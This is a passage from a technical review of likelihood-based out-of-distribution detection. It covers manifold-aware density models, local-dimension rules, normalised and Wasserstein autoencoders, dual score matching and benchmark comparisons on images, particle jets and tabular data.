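The proposed remedy is to train in two steps. An encoder $g$ and a decoder $G$ first learn to compress each input to a short code and restore it. These networks then stay fixed while an ordinary density model $p_Z$ learns the distribution of the codes. The codes fill their own space, so the density has no empty directions in which to grow. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that if the decoder restores the data exactly, a model with the right distribution of codes also has the right distribution of data. With smooth networks, the density along the surface is

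$$p(x) = p_Z(g(x))\,\left|\det J^\top J\right|^{-1/2}$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder at $g(x)$. The determinant corrects for how much the decoder stretches the code space.

To test the remedy, the group compared samples from different models using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the neural-network features of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower scores are better. On images of house numbers, a VAE scored 311.5. Adding a normalising flow over its codes and training both together by maximum likelihood lowered the score to 252.6, while training the same architecture in two steps lowered it to 52.9. A larger VAE trained on data with added Gaussian noise, which should remove the mismatch in dimension, still scored 302.2.

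Two-step models did not always get better FID scores. On CIFAR-10, an autoregressive model trained on noisy data scored 136.1, while its two-step counterpart scored 186.9 (lower is better). The group judged the two-step samples better by eye and marked such scores as unreliable. That may be right, but it also makes FID weaker evidence in the cases where it agreed with the theory.

The 2024 survey gives another reason for the success of two-step models, which include the latent diffusion models behind many image generators. It shows that they approximately minimise the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. This distance stays finite when two distributions lie on different surfaces, so it can still guide training where the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite.

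Detection improved less than sample quality. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues scored images by the density of their codes and measured how often a single threshold classified them correctly. Guessing would give 50%. When the models were trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST was the unfamiliar set, a flow on pixels reached 36.4% and a flow on an autoencoder's codes reached 95.4%. When they were trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers were the unfamiliar set, the same change raised accuracy from 18.6% to 46.1%. The best combination they tried on this pair reached 49.3%, so house numbers still tended to score as more normal than CIFAR-10 images.

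The density of an image's code depends only on where the encoder maps the image, not on how well the decoder reconstructs it. Adding the reconstruction error to the score might not have fixed these detectors, because Yoon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 autoencoder reconstructed house numbers more accurately than photographs.

### A flow with two scores

Brehmer and Cranmer (2020), in *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation*, model the surface and the density together in a manifold-learning flow. An invertible network $f$ turns a pair of codes $(u, v)$ into an input $x$. The surface is the set of points where $v = 0$, so $u$ gives a position along it and $v$ covers the directions away from it. A second flow models the density of $u$.

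To evaluate an input, the model runs $f$ backwards to get $(u, v)$, sets $v$ to zero and runs $f$ forwards again to get a point $x'$ on the surface. This gives two scores: the distance $\|x - x'\|$ from the surface and the density at $x'$ along it. An ordinary flow combines these into one number, so a low likelihood could mean either that an input is off the surface or that it lies on a sparse part of it. The earlier points (0, 0.1) and (0, 1000) share the same nearest point on the axis, so they would have the same density along the surface but different distances from it.

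The scores have different units, and a detector that needs one ranking has to choose an exchange rate. If we assume Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ around the surface, the rate follows:

$$\ln p(x) \approx \ln p_{\text{surface}}(x') - \frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const.}$$

At $\sigma = 0.1$, a distance of 1 from the surface has the same weight as 50 nats of log-density, and at $\sigma = 0.01$ it has the same weight as 5,000. The training data can suggest a value of $\sigma$ for genuine inputs, but they can't show how far from the surface unfamiliar inputs will fall.

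Maximum likelihood alone can't train such a model, as Brehmer and Cranmer show with another line in the plane. The data lie on the vertical axis, with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a line through the origin at an angle $\alpha$ to the horizontal, with a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ along it. Projecting a data point at height $y$ onto the line gives the position $y\sin\alpha$, so the average log-likelihood is

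$$-\ln\sigma - \frac{\sin^2\alpha}{2\sigma^2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

For a given angle, the best width is $\sigma = \sin\alpha$, which leaves $-\ln\sin\alpha$ plus a constant. The logarithmic term is 0 for the correct line, at 90 degrees. It is 4.0 nats for a line at 1 degree, almost perpendicular to the data, and grows without limit as the angle approaches zero. The wrong line scores higher because it projects all the data onto nearly the same point.

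Adding the reconstruction error to the loss doesn't remove this solution. The average squared error is $\cos^2\alpha$, which never exceeds 1, so an unlimited gain in likelihood eventually outweighs it. Brehmer and Cranmer instead train $f$ on reconstruction error alone and the flow over $u$ on likelihood alone.

This also avoids most of the computation. An ordinary flow multiplies one simple determinant per layer, but $\det J^\top J$ doesn't factor by layer, and computing it requires every entry of each layer's derivative matrix. Training can omit this term because it doesn't depend on the flow over $u$, but computing the density of a new input still requires it.

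The user has to supply the dimension of the surface. Likelihoods can't be meaningfully compared across dimensions, because a density per unit of length and a density per unit of area have different units. Brehmer and Cranmer suggest training a model for each candidate dimension and looking for the dimension below which reconstruction gets worse. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used 20 for all their image experiments without tuning it. They note that too small a dimension prevents the model from learning the surface, while too large a dimension leaves some manifold overfitting.

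The standard manifold-learning flow also assumes that the surface is connected, so data in separate clusters may need several such models. *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021) gives theoretical results on what these flows can represent, and the results cover an architecture that Brehmer and Cranmer used. But a flow that can represent a surface won't necessarily learn it in training.

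There is some evidence that surface models are less prone to likelihood reversals. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that their entropy decomposition doesn't apply directly to such models, and that related flows trained on FashionMNIST correctly gave MNIST a lower likelihood. They only conjecture that these facts are connected.

### Reading likelihood together with local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues take an already trained flow or diffusion model and estimate the local intrinsic dimension around a given input, which is the number of directions in which the model's samples can vary there. They argue that a region can have high density but almost no probability mass if the model's distribution there is very thin in many directions.

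They illustrate this with a mixture of two distant Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar one has width $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller width $\varepsilon$ in the third, like a sheet. The unfamiliar one has width $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two, like a thread, and it holds only a tiny share $\delta$ of the mass. The density at the centre of a Gaussian is proportional to its mass divided by the product of its widths, so

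$$\frac{p(\text{centre of thread})}{p(\text{centre of sheet})} \approx \frac{\delta/(\sigma\varepsilon^2)}{1/(\sigma^2\varepsilon)} = \frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

If $\sigma = 1$, $\delta$ is one in a million and $\varepsilon$ is one in ten million, the thread is ten times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from it. Each further direction the model flattens multiplies the density by another $\sigma/\varepsilon$ without changing the mass.

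The resulting rule accepts an input only if its likelihood and its local dimension each exceed a threshold. A low likelihood means that the input is improbable under the model. A high likelihood with a low local dimension suggests a spike in density that contains almost no probability mass.

The dimension has to be computed from the model itself, because standard estimators examine the samples nearest to a point, and the model produces no samples near an image of a house number. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues compute the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to images. Its singular values measure how far a small step in the noise moves the image in each of 3,072 independent directions. They estimate the dimension as the number of singular values above a cutoff $\tau$.

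One method for estimating the local dimension of the data surface with a diffusion model adds a little noise to an image many times and records the direction in which the network would move each noisy copy. These directions should point back towards the surface, at right angles to it, so the number of independent directions estimates how many dimensions the surface lacks. Subtracting that number from 3,072, the number of input values in a CIFAR-sized image, gives the estimated local dimension. The method needs more noisy copies than input values, so a single image of this size requires over 3,000 evaluations of the network.

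No single cutoff worked for all datasets. The group therefore sets $\tau$ so that the estimates for training images match those from a simple nearest-neighbour method, which works there because training images have neighbours. These are the AUROCs with and without the dimension:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
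| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The improvement on house numbers and digits is large and requires no second model, compressor or outside images. The scatterplots also fit the explanation, since digits have both a higher likelihood and a lower dimension than clothing under the FashionMNIST flow.

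The scoring method somewhat overstates the rule's performance. A detector with two thresholds has no single ROC curve, so the group tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the best detection rate at each rate of false alarms. Some pairs switch the dimension threshold off, so the combined rule can't score below plain likelihood, and the ties in the last row are the lowest scores it could have received. Choosing the best pair also requires the unfamiliar images, so an engineer who has to fix both thresholds in advance can do no better than these figures and will probably do worse.

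Dimension is also only a stand-in for volume. It counts how many of a region's widths are large, but volume also depends on the widths themselves. In the entropy example, a perfect flow for the wide Gaussian leaves every point where it is, so all its singular values are 1 and the local dimension is 3,072 everywhere. Samples from the narrow Gaussian have a higher density and the same dimension, so the rule accepts them. The method can detect a spike that a model has put in the wrong place, but it doesn't help when a correct density is higher near its centre.

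Kamkari and colleagues therefore fall between the two camps on whether the density is wrong. They agree with Zhang and colleagues that photographs and house numbers don't overlap, but they don't blame a poor overall fit, because a model can be accurate almost everywhere and still have such spikes. To explain why the spikes fall on house numbers, they rely on the earlier finding that flows assign higher density to images with predictable pixels.

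They also admit that the dimension estimates for diffusion models differ greatly from those of established methods. The rule probably works anyway because it uses only the order of the estimates. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for the geometric explanation, since any quantity that is lower for simple images would produce a similar table.

### Turning reconstruction error into an energy

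Yoon and colleagues supply the normalising constant that an ordinary autoencoder lacks. Their normalised autoencoder treats the reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ as an energy:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-\ell(x)/T}$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how quickly the density falls as the error rises. Training works as in any energy-based model, so an unfamiliar input that the decoder restores well should turn up among the negative samples and lose its low error.

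The linear autoencoder reconstructs every point on an infinite line perfectly. If its reconstruction error is used as an energy, every point on that line has the same density, so the total mass is infinite. A normalised model must have a finite normalising constant, which rules this out. Yoon and colleagues show that a linear normalised autoencoder is a Gaussian, whose density decreases in every direction from its mean.

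Normalisation also makes the reconstruction error depend on how common an input is. If the model fits perfectly, $\ell(x)$ equals $-T\ln p^*(x)$ plus a constant. When two kinds of scene are equally varied but one is 99 times rarer, the rarer kind's reconstruction error should be higher by $T\ln 99$, or about $4.6\,T$. Training an ordinary autoencoder doesn't favour such a difference, because restoring both kinds perfectly would minimise the loss. In the normalised version, reconstruction error and likelihood rank all inputs identically, so a user doesn't have to choose between them.

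All of this depends on the negative samples, and short Markov chains that start from the data or from random noise can leave the density wrong. Yoon and colleagues use the autoencoder's own structure to find better starting points, a method they call on-manifold initialisation:

1. Draw a random code.
2. Run a Langevin chain in the space of codes, moving towards codes whose decoded image has a low reconstruction error.
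3. Decode the final code into an image on the decoder's surface.
4. Run a second Langevin chain from there in the space of images, and use its endpoint as the negative sample.

Images that the autoencoder restores well should lie close to the surface, and a code has far fewer values than an image. This search therefore starts much nearer to the model's high-density regions. In the two-dimensional test with eight clusters, this search recovered the correct density, while the other ways of starting a chain did not.

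The benefit carried over to handwritten digits. With each digit in turn left out of training and used as the outlier, the average AUROC was 0.677 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.955 for the normalised one. Normalised autoencoders with the same chain settings but the older starting points averaged only 0.679 and 0.682, so normalisation added almost nothing until the negative samples reached the right places. The hardest digits improved most, with AUROC rising from 0.131 to 0.919 for the 1 and from 0.537 to 0.934 for the 9.

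The results for models trained on CIFAR-10 were:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary autoencoder | Normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Single grey level | 0.006 | 0.963 |
| SVHN | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CelebA | 0.655 | 0.887 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.650 | 0.819 |
| Random pixels | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The group tuned its settings on unfamiliar images other than these test sets, using flat grey images for the digit experiment and MNIST digits for this one. That choice may partly explain the success on house numbers, since MNIST digits and house numbers are both simple compared with CIFAR-10 images.

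The sampling method may also improve detection for reasons largely unrelated to the accuracy of the density. Yoon and colleagues observe that simple images tend to lie on the decoder's surface, where their sampling chains begin. Short chains from there could visit simple images much more often than their probability mass warrants, and so raise the error on those images more than maximum likelihood would. This would help a detector but make the density less accurate. The model's samples are consistent with this explanation, since they are worse than those from models built for generation.

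Training on images required first pretraining the network as an ordinary autoencoder and adding a penalty to the loss to stop the energy of the negative samples from growing without limit.

Researchers are still developing methods that model support and density together. Zemouri (2026), in *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection*, trains a separate energy network alongside an autoencoder. The method generates an image by alternating between ten Langevin steps on the energy and a pass through the autoencoder, which pulls the image back towards the surface it has learned. On MNIST, the full method reached an FID of 2,834, measured with a digit classifier's features, against 18,985 for a conventional autoencoder. The jointly trained autoencoder alone reached 3,463, so most of the gain came from learning a better surface. The test covers only handwritten digits, and many methods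 that succeed on digits fail on photographs.

### Particle jets and the Wasserstein version

The CMS Collaboration tested the normalised autoencoder on its semivisible jets, for which an ordinary autoencoder had ended up doing no better than chance. The data set had 47,000 background jets, and the network was small, with 534 weights. Because each jet had only eight measurements, the physicists could compare the negative samples directly with the data.

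The loss was the average energy of the training jets minus that of the negative samples:

$$\mathcal{L} = E_+ - E_-$$

For a fixed set of samples, this loss has the right gradient, but its value doesn't measure how good the model is. A perfect model has a loss of zero, since its samples follow the same distribution as the data, but training drove the loss below zero. Once $E_+ $ could fall no further, training lowered the loss by increasing $E_-$, until both energies diverged. The huge errors produced huge steps in the Markov chain, which pushed the negative samples to the edges of the permitted region, where they no longer represented the model.

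Replacing the loss with $\ln\cosh(E_+ - E_-)$ removed the incentive to push the energy difference below zero, because this function is smallest when the two energies are equal. Training became stable, and detection improved for about 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. It then worsened as the low-error region spread beyond the background and began to cover the signal. The average energies stayed equal, so the loss did not reflect this change. Two groups of jets can have the same average reconstruction error and still lie in quite different places.

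The physicists needed a measure of where the negative samples were. They chose the Wasserstein distance,

$$W(p^*, p_\theta) = \inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')\sim\gamma}\,\|x - x'\|$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing training jets $x$ with negative samples $x'$. If negative samples appear far from the data, some jets must have distant partners and $W$ rises. It did rise when detection began to fail, although its calculation involves no signal jets, so it could tell the physicists when to stop.

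Their Wasserstein normalised autoencoder uses $W$ itself as the loss. $W$ depends only on the positions of the training jets and the negative samples, so the network's weights affect it only through the steps of the Markov chain that produced the samples. The software therefore has to record every step and backpropagate through the whole chain.

Training no longer diverged or collapsed, and detection was best when $W$ was smallest. The new model separated signal from background well across a grid of hypothetical signals, and it matched or outperformed the normalised autoencoder. Retraining from different random weights changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. The model worked equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so the loss made a narrow code unnecessary. It could also detect top-quark jets after training on semivisible jets.

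Training never included signal jets, but the method still used some knowledge of the signal, because the CMS Collaboration chose the settings of the Markov chain partly by how well the detector separated signal from background. It limited the resulting bias by also requiring the negative samples to match the data, and it rejected settings that gave a higher AUROC but failed this check. It is unclear whether the same settings would suit an entirely different kind of signal.

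Matching samples to data also guarantees less than it appears to, as Kim and Ye's short chains showed. The physicists' chains take only ten steps per update, though most continue from a previous chain. If the network reconstructs inputs from some region well but no chain reaches that region, $W$ stays small and outliers there can go undetected. The collaboration lists poor sampling among the remaining risks, along with anomalies hidden in the training data, which would be hard to exclude when training on real collisions.

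Calculating $W$ took about 90% of the time for each training batch, and large batches could make training ten times slower than for the normalised autoencoder. The finished detector still runs as fast as an ordinary autoencoder.

High dimensions are a more serious obstacle, because the error in estimating $W$ from $n$ points can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. With a batch of 4,096 points, this factor is 0.35 for the eight measurements of a jet. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image it is 0.997, so the batch is hardly better than a single point. The collaboration suggests replacing $W$ with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages distances between one-dimensional projections of the data and converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension.

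## Do better density models still prefer the wrong images?

Density models have improved since Glow, but several recent ones still give their highest densities to blank, blurry or sparse images. If poor estimation caused the likelihood reversal, better models should show less of it. These results therefore suggest that density is the wrong quantity to threshold, but only if the new densities are accurate at those images, which is much harder to check than the fit to ordinary photographs.

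### Learning the slope in the noise level

Ordinary score matching learns the slopes of a log density and can get the relative heights of separate clusters wrong. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) adds a second objective to correct this. Its network $U_\theta(y,t)$ outputs the energy of a noisy image $y$, where $t$ is the variance of the Gaussian noise. The energy therefore has one slope with respect to $y$ and another with respect to $t$.

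For a single clean image $x$ with $d$ values, the negative log density of a noisy version $y$ is

$$\frac{\|y-x\|^2}{2t} + \frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi t)$$

Many clean images could have produced the same $y$. The true slopes of the energy are the derivatives of this expression, averaged over those images:

$$\nabla_y U = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{y-x}{t}\,\Big|\,y\right], \qquad \partial_t U = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d}{2t} - \frac{\|y-x\|^2}{2t^2}\,\Big|\,y\right]$$

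Training doesn't need to compute these averages, because a network that minimises squared error against a varying target learns the target's average. Each step takes a photograph, adds noise, and compares the network's two slopes with the two bracketed expressions for that photograph. The first comparison is the usual denoising objective of diffusion models, and the second is new.

Slopes determine an energy only up to a constant. With the first objective alone, this constant could differ at every noise level. The second objective links the noise levels, so only one constant remains, and it can be determined at the highest noise level. The variance $t$ there is 1,000, while pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a noisy image is almost pure Gaussian noise, with an average energy of $\frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi e t)$. Shifting all the energies by the same constant, so that the network's average at the highest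 noise level matches this value, normalises the density at every noise level, including zero.

The group tested the method on an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The samples lie in two thin shells with almost nothing between them. Each shell holds half of the probability mass, but the inner one is about $e^{1386}$ times as dense because it has much less volume. When the network was trained only on the denoising objective, even at many noise levels, its estimate of the shells' relative density depended on its random starting weights. Dual score matching recovered the true density.

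### The fit to ImageNet

On ImageNet images at 64 by 64 pixels, the model reached 3.36 bits per dimension, compared with 3.81 for Glow, 3.40 for the diffusion model VDM and 2.99 for TarFlow, a recent normalising flow. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the dataset has two versions and the choice between them can change a score by about 0.3 bits. Guth and colleagues used the smoother version, which is easier to model, while Glow, VDM and TarFlow apparently used the other. Their normalisation is also approximate, so 3.36 is an estimate that could be too low or too high. The model performs about as well as other strong models, but it isn't clearly the best.

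However, it scores 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while a standard diffusion network needs more than three hours. But it takes about four times as long to train.

The group also checked whether the density a network assigns to an image depends on the particular training set. They split the data into two halves, trained a separate network on $N$ images from each, and compared the two networks' log densities for all $2N$ images. At small $N$, the log densities differed widely between the networks. With 100,000 training images per network, the two log densities for each image were nearly the same, although high-density images needed more training data before the values matched.

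### Photographs whose densities differ by a factor of $10^{14{,}000}$

To study the density itself, Guth and colleagues trained a greyscale version with 4,096 values per image and used it to estimate the density of the 50,000 ImageNet test pictures. The densest picture had about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the density of the least dense. High-density pictures show small objects on blank, often white backgrounds, while low-density pictures are full of fine texture. A flat grey image had a higher density than all the example photographs in the group's histogram, and random noise had a lower one. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same order with Glow in 2018. Changing a picture's brightness had little effect on its density, but raising its contrast lowered it.

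This range is hard to reconcile with the thin-shell picture of a typical set. For a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the log densities of samples have a standard deviation of about 45 nats. The group's fitted curve for the ImageNet pictures implies a standard deviation of about 3,800 nats, or 1.35 bits per dimension. Under Glow, the average gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs was smaller, about 1.1 bits per dimension. A typicality test on single images has to allow for such a wide spread among natural images.

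The other half of the typical-set account, that density and frequency need not match, looks stronger than before. All of these pictures appeared in a test set of 50,000, so opposite differences in volume must almost cancel the differences in density. We can therefore infer very little from a picture's density about how often pictures like it occur.

The log densities follow a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, here with its long tail on the high-density side. The group points out that a simple model produces the same shape. In this model, each point lies in a random direction from a centre, at an exponentially distributed distance $r$. The volume available at distance $r$ grows as $r^{d-1}$, so the log density is roughly $-(d-1)\ln r$, and the negative logarithm of an exponential variable has a Gumbel distribution. If the centre is a flat grey image and $r$ is contrast, the flat image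 correctly has the highest density. Photographs may not be distributed like this, but the example shows that the 2018 ordering could come from a correct density.

Guth and colleagues also offer a general explanation of the reversal. Suppose a class of images has frequency $f$ and fills a volume of $r^d$, where $r$ is now the width of the region. Its energy is

$$U = d\ln r - \ln f$$

In 4,096 dimensions, density depends mostly on the volume of the region a class occupies. Making that region 1% narrower in every dimension raises the log density by 41 nats, while making the class 99 times as common raises it by only 4.6.

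The explanation requires $f$, the class's share of the mass, to be above zero, but $f$ can be extremely small. A class with a volume advantage of 2,300 nats, about the size of Glow's gap for house numbers, keeps the higher density until its share falls to around one in $10^{1000}$. If the share is exactly zero, the class has no density. The two views of the reversal differ on whether the share is zero or merely tiny, and no sample of photographs could distinguish these cases.

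### Pictures on surfaces and pictures that fill the space

The same network gives an estimate of local dimension. An ideal denoiser removes noise that points away from the data but can't remove noise that points along them. If the data near $x$ lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, the remaining squared error is about $kt$, so the group defines the local dimension as

$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\|x - \mathbb{E}[x\,|\,y]\|^2\,\big|\,x\big]$$

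For noise variances between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-2}$, the local dimension around the pictures covered almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096. It was low around plain, high-density pictures, while around textured ones it was nearly full even at fairly high noise. The result is less certain at the lowest noise levels, because image files round each pixel to one of 256 values, which blurs any structure finer than a variance of about $10^{-5}$.

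A single low-dimensional surface therefore describes ImageNet poorly, at least at these scales. This also complicates the rule of Kamkari and colleagues, which treats high likelihood with low local dimension as the sign of a spike that holds almost no mass. Plain photographs in ImageNet also have high likelihood and low local dimension, but Guth and colleagues argue that the mass around them is of the same order as the mass around textured ones. The rule could still work if house numbers are more extreme than plain photographs, but its thresholds would have to be set so that it doesn't flag the plain photographs too.

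### Greyscale photographs in a colour collection

*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends dual score matching to noise that varies across pixels or spatial frequencies, so that one model can fill in missing regions and sharpen blurred pictures. The model has about 70 million parameters, compared with 13 million in the original dual score matching network, and was trained on colour images from ImageNet, but it still assigns the highest density to plain pictures.

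Its log densities also have a second peak, made up of greyscale photographs from ImageNet, near 38 decibels per dimension. Each 10 decibels means a factor of ten in density for every value in the image. The earlier colour model's average works out at about 14 on the same scale.

A rough calculation shows why an accurate model should favour greyscale photographs. A greyscale photograph in a colour file has three identical channels, so only 4,096 of its 12,288 values are free. Guth and colleagues estimate an entropy of 4.20 bits per value for greyscale pictures, or about 17,200 bits per picture. At 3.36 bits per value, a colour picture takes about 41,300 bits. Each greyscale photograph should therefore be roughly $2^{24{,}000}$ times as probable as a typical colour one. If only one photograph in a hundred is greyscale, that reduces this advantage by just 7 bits.

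Greyscale photographs belong to the collection, so extrapolation can't explain their high density. Here, a correct model assigns higher density to a simple minority of the images. Bishop's rule would never flag these photographs, but a typicality test might wrongly reject them.

We can learn little about greyscale photographs themselves from the exact height of the peak. At 38 decibels, the model's score is below zero bits per dimension, which is impossible for the probability of an 8-bit image. The score can fall this low because the model treats pixel values as continuous, so it can concentrate its density within less than one grey level in the 8,192 directions in which greyscale pictures don't vary. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call this effect manifold overfitting.

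Zilberstein and colleagues checked their model's densities on a problem with a known answer. They added noise to a central square of a picture, then searched for the square size and noise level that gave the noisy picture the highest density. On small pictures, the search recovered both accurately, but it failed to recover the size when the model was trained without the second objective. On larger pictures of cats, it recovered the right square but estimated the noise level as 0.2 when it was 1. These checks compare densities for noisy versions of real photographs, so they test the model close to its data.

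### The densest images in a diffusion model

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched directly for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. Their sampler generates an image in the normal way down to a chosen noise level, then heads for the most probable clean image given the noisy one. Following that target exactly would cost at least 6,000 times as much per step on CIFAR-10, so they use an approximation that is exact only for Gaussian data:

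$$dy_s = \big(f(s)\,y_s - g^2(s)\,\nabla \log p_s(y_s)\big)\,ds$$

Here $s$ runs from the chosen noise level down to zero, and the noise schedule determines $f$ and $g$. The equation is the usual random sampler with the random term removed, so nothing counteracts the pull towards higher density.

Even this approximation found far denser images than ordinary sampling did. The table gives average scores in bits per dimension, with the best noise level for each model:

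| Diffusion model | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for likelihood | 4.44 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for sample quality | 4.23 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| FFHQ portraits, 256 × 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

Switching to the search at a high noise level gave nearly blank images, switching at a moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, and switching at a low level gave blurry pictures. Karczewski and colleagues report that the training sets contain no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, they also drew 512 ordinary samples from the same noisy starting point, at several noise levels, and none had as high a density as the image their method found. The negative scores again indicate density concentrated within less than one grey level.

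Blurring test portraits always raised their likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Across 1,344 images, the likelihood the model assigned to an image had a correlation of 0.97 with how small its PNG file was. This probably overstates the link for ordinary photographs, because the set contained 192 images at each of seven blur strengths, and blur affects both likelihood and file size.

These results show that the reversal also occurs for images selected by their density under the model itself, not only for images from another dataset. They are consistent with both views. The high density of a heavily blurred portrait could be correct if such images occupy almost no volume, or it could be an error if a source of sharp portraits could never produce one. Other recent models, including the flow-matching model of Bomatter and colleagues, still show the pattern despite their better fit.

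### Stable estimates and correct ones

The agreement between the two ImageNet networks is good evidence that the density they assign to a photograph doesn't depend on which photographs they were trained on. Shared architecture alone can't explain it, since networks with the same architecture disagreed when trained on less data. But two networks can agree and both be wrong, as Guth and colleagues acknowledge. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that Glow models trained on entirely different collections ranked images almost identically, which suggests that a shared tendency to assign smooth images higher density can also produce agreement.

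The comparison also used only training photographs, so it doesn't test agreement on house numbers or cartoons. Guth and colleagues warn that their objective doesn't control the energy outside the support, which could make OOD detection unreliable. Their success with the two Gaussians doesn't remove this concern, because the network in that test could represent only energies of the correct mathematical form. Fitting the shells was therefore enough to get the energy right in the empty space too, whereas fitting an image network to its training data doesn't guarantee correct energies elsewhere.

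Even on photographs, the agreement is too coarse to recover how often each kind of scene occurs. The group puts the remaining error at about 0.1 decibels per dimension, or about 94 nats over 4,096 dimensions. In the earlier example, reversing the proportions of day and night scenes changes the log density of any one scene by only 4.6 nats.

An experiment with known densities could show whether a model ranks unfamiliar images correctly. Zhang and colleagues' two PixelCNN++ models of FashionMNIST clothing would be suitable sources of images, because the ordinary one ranks MNIST digits above clothing and the one trained against digits ranks them below it. Researchers could draw a large training set from each model, train a new density model on those samples alone, and use it to score the digits. Repeating this with larger models and more samples would show whether better estimation changes the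 ranking.

If the new models rank digits high for the first source and low for the second, learned densities carry information about images far from the data, and a reversal in a good model of photographs is evidence about the photographs. If they rank digits high for both, the ranking comes from the model, and a reversal on real photographs can't be used to choose between the two views. Wang and colleagues tested only the case in which the true density is higher for the outliers. The second outcome is more likely because the penalty for misplaced mass is small when, as expected for both sources, a training set of ordinary size contains no digits.

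## How density, support and combined detectors compare on the same data

We can measure how well a detector built on a learned density works, even though we can't yet check directly whether the density is right for an image of a house number. Two studies from 2026 each ran many detectors on the same data. On tables of measurements, plain likelihood did better than methods that model only the support. On images, plain likelihood failed again, and two of its best-known corrections did slightly worse on average than likelihood alone.

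### Plain likelihood on 47 tables

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested Bishop's rule on tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements. They used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public anomaly-detection benchmark, because researchers who pick their own datasets can easily flatter their own method. The score was the log-likelihood under NICE, an early normalising flow whose volume term is the same for every input. Each flow was trained on half of the normal rows and tested on the other half together with all the anomalies. The group ran 13 other detectors in the same way, including these five:

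| Detector | What it scores | Mean AUROC | Average rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE flow | Density | 0.858 | 3.7 |
| DRL | Learned representation of the row | 0.836 | 5.0 |
| Local outlier factor | Density relative to nearby points | 0.817 | 6.1 |
| Deep SVDD | Distance from the centre of a learned sphere | 0.769 | 7.7 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.656 | 10.3 |
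| DAGMM | Density of an autoencoder's codes and errors | 0.647 | 11.5 |

The one-class support vector machine may be better than these results suggest, because it depends heavily on the width of its kernel and every method had to use a single setting for all 47 datasets. The group chose each setting by its average AUROC on those same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies and inflates every method's score to some degree. DAGMM, which combines density with reconstruction error, had the worst average rank, but it dates from 2018, and the study included none of the newer combined detectors.

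More flexible flows didn't help. RealNVP did worse than NICE on every overall measure, and a masked autoregressive flow had the lower AUROC on five of the seven datasets where it trained stably. Plain likelihood also beat the typicality test, so treating unusually high density as suspicious offered little benefit in these results.

### What counts as a failure

A low AUROC can mean that the likelihood is misleading or just that the anomalies are hard to find. Kim and colleagues try to separate the two by comparing the flow with other detectors. Let $A_0$ be the flow's AUROC and $A_1,\dots,A_k$ those of its competitors. They count a "counterintuitive" failure if

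$$\frac{1}{k}\,\#\{i : A_i > A_0\} > \beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{i:\,A_i > A_0}(A_i - A_0) > \gamma$$

The criterion requires most competitors to beat the flow, each by a large margin. No tabular dataset met it for any of the values tried, which ranged from 8/13 to 12/13 for $\beta$ and from 0.3 to 0.6 for $\gamma$.

The second condition is too strict, because one competitor that barely beats the flow is enough to rule out a failure. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Glow's likelihood scores 0.064. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) reproduces a WAIC score of 0.143 for the same pair. If WAIC were among the competitors, the narrowest win over Glow would be at most 0.079, and the best-known likelihood reversal would not count as a failure.

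The finding doesn't depend on the definition. No competitor beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any table. The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 competitors also scored below 0.5 there, and the best reached only 0.632.

### Why tables might be easier

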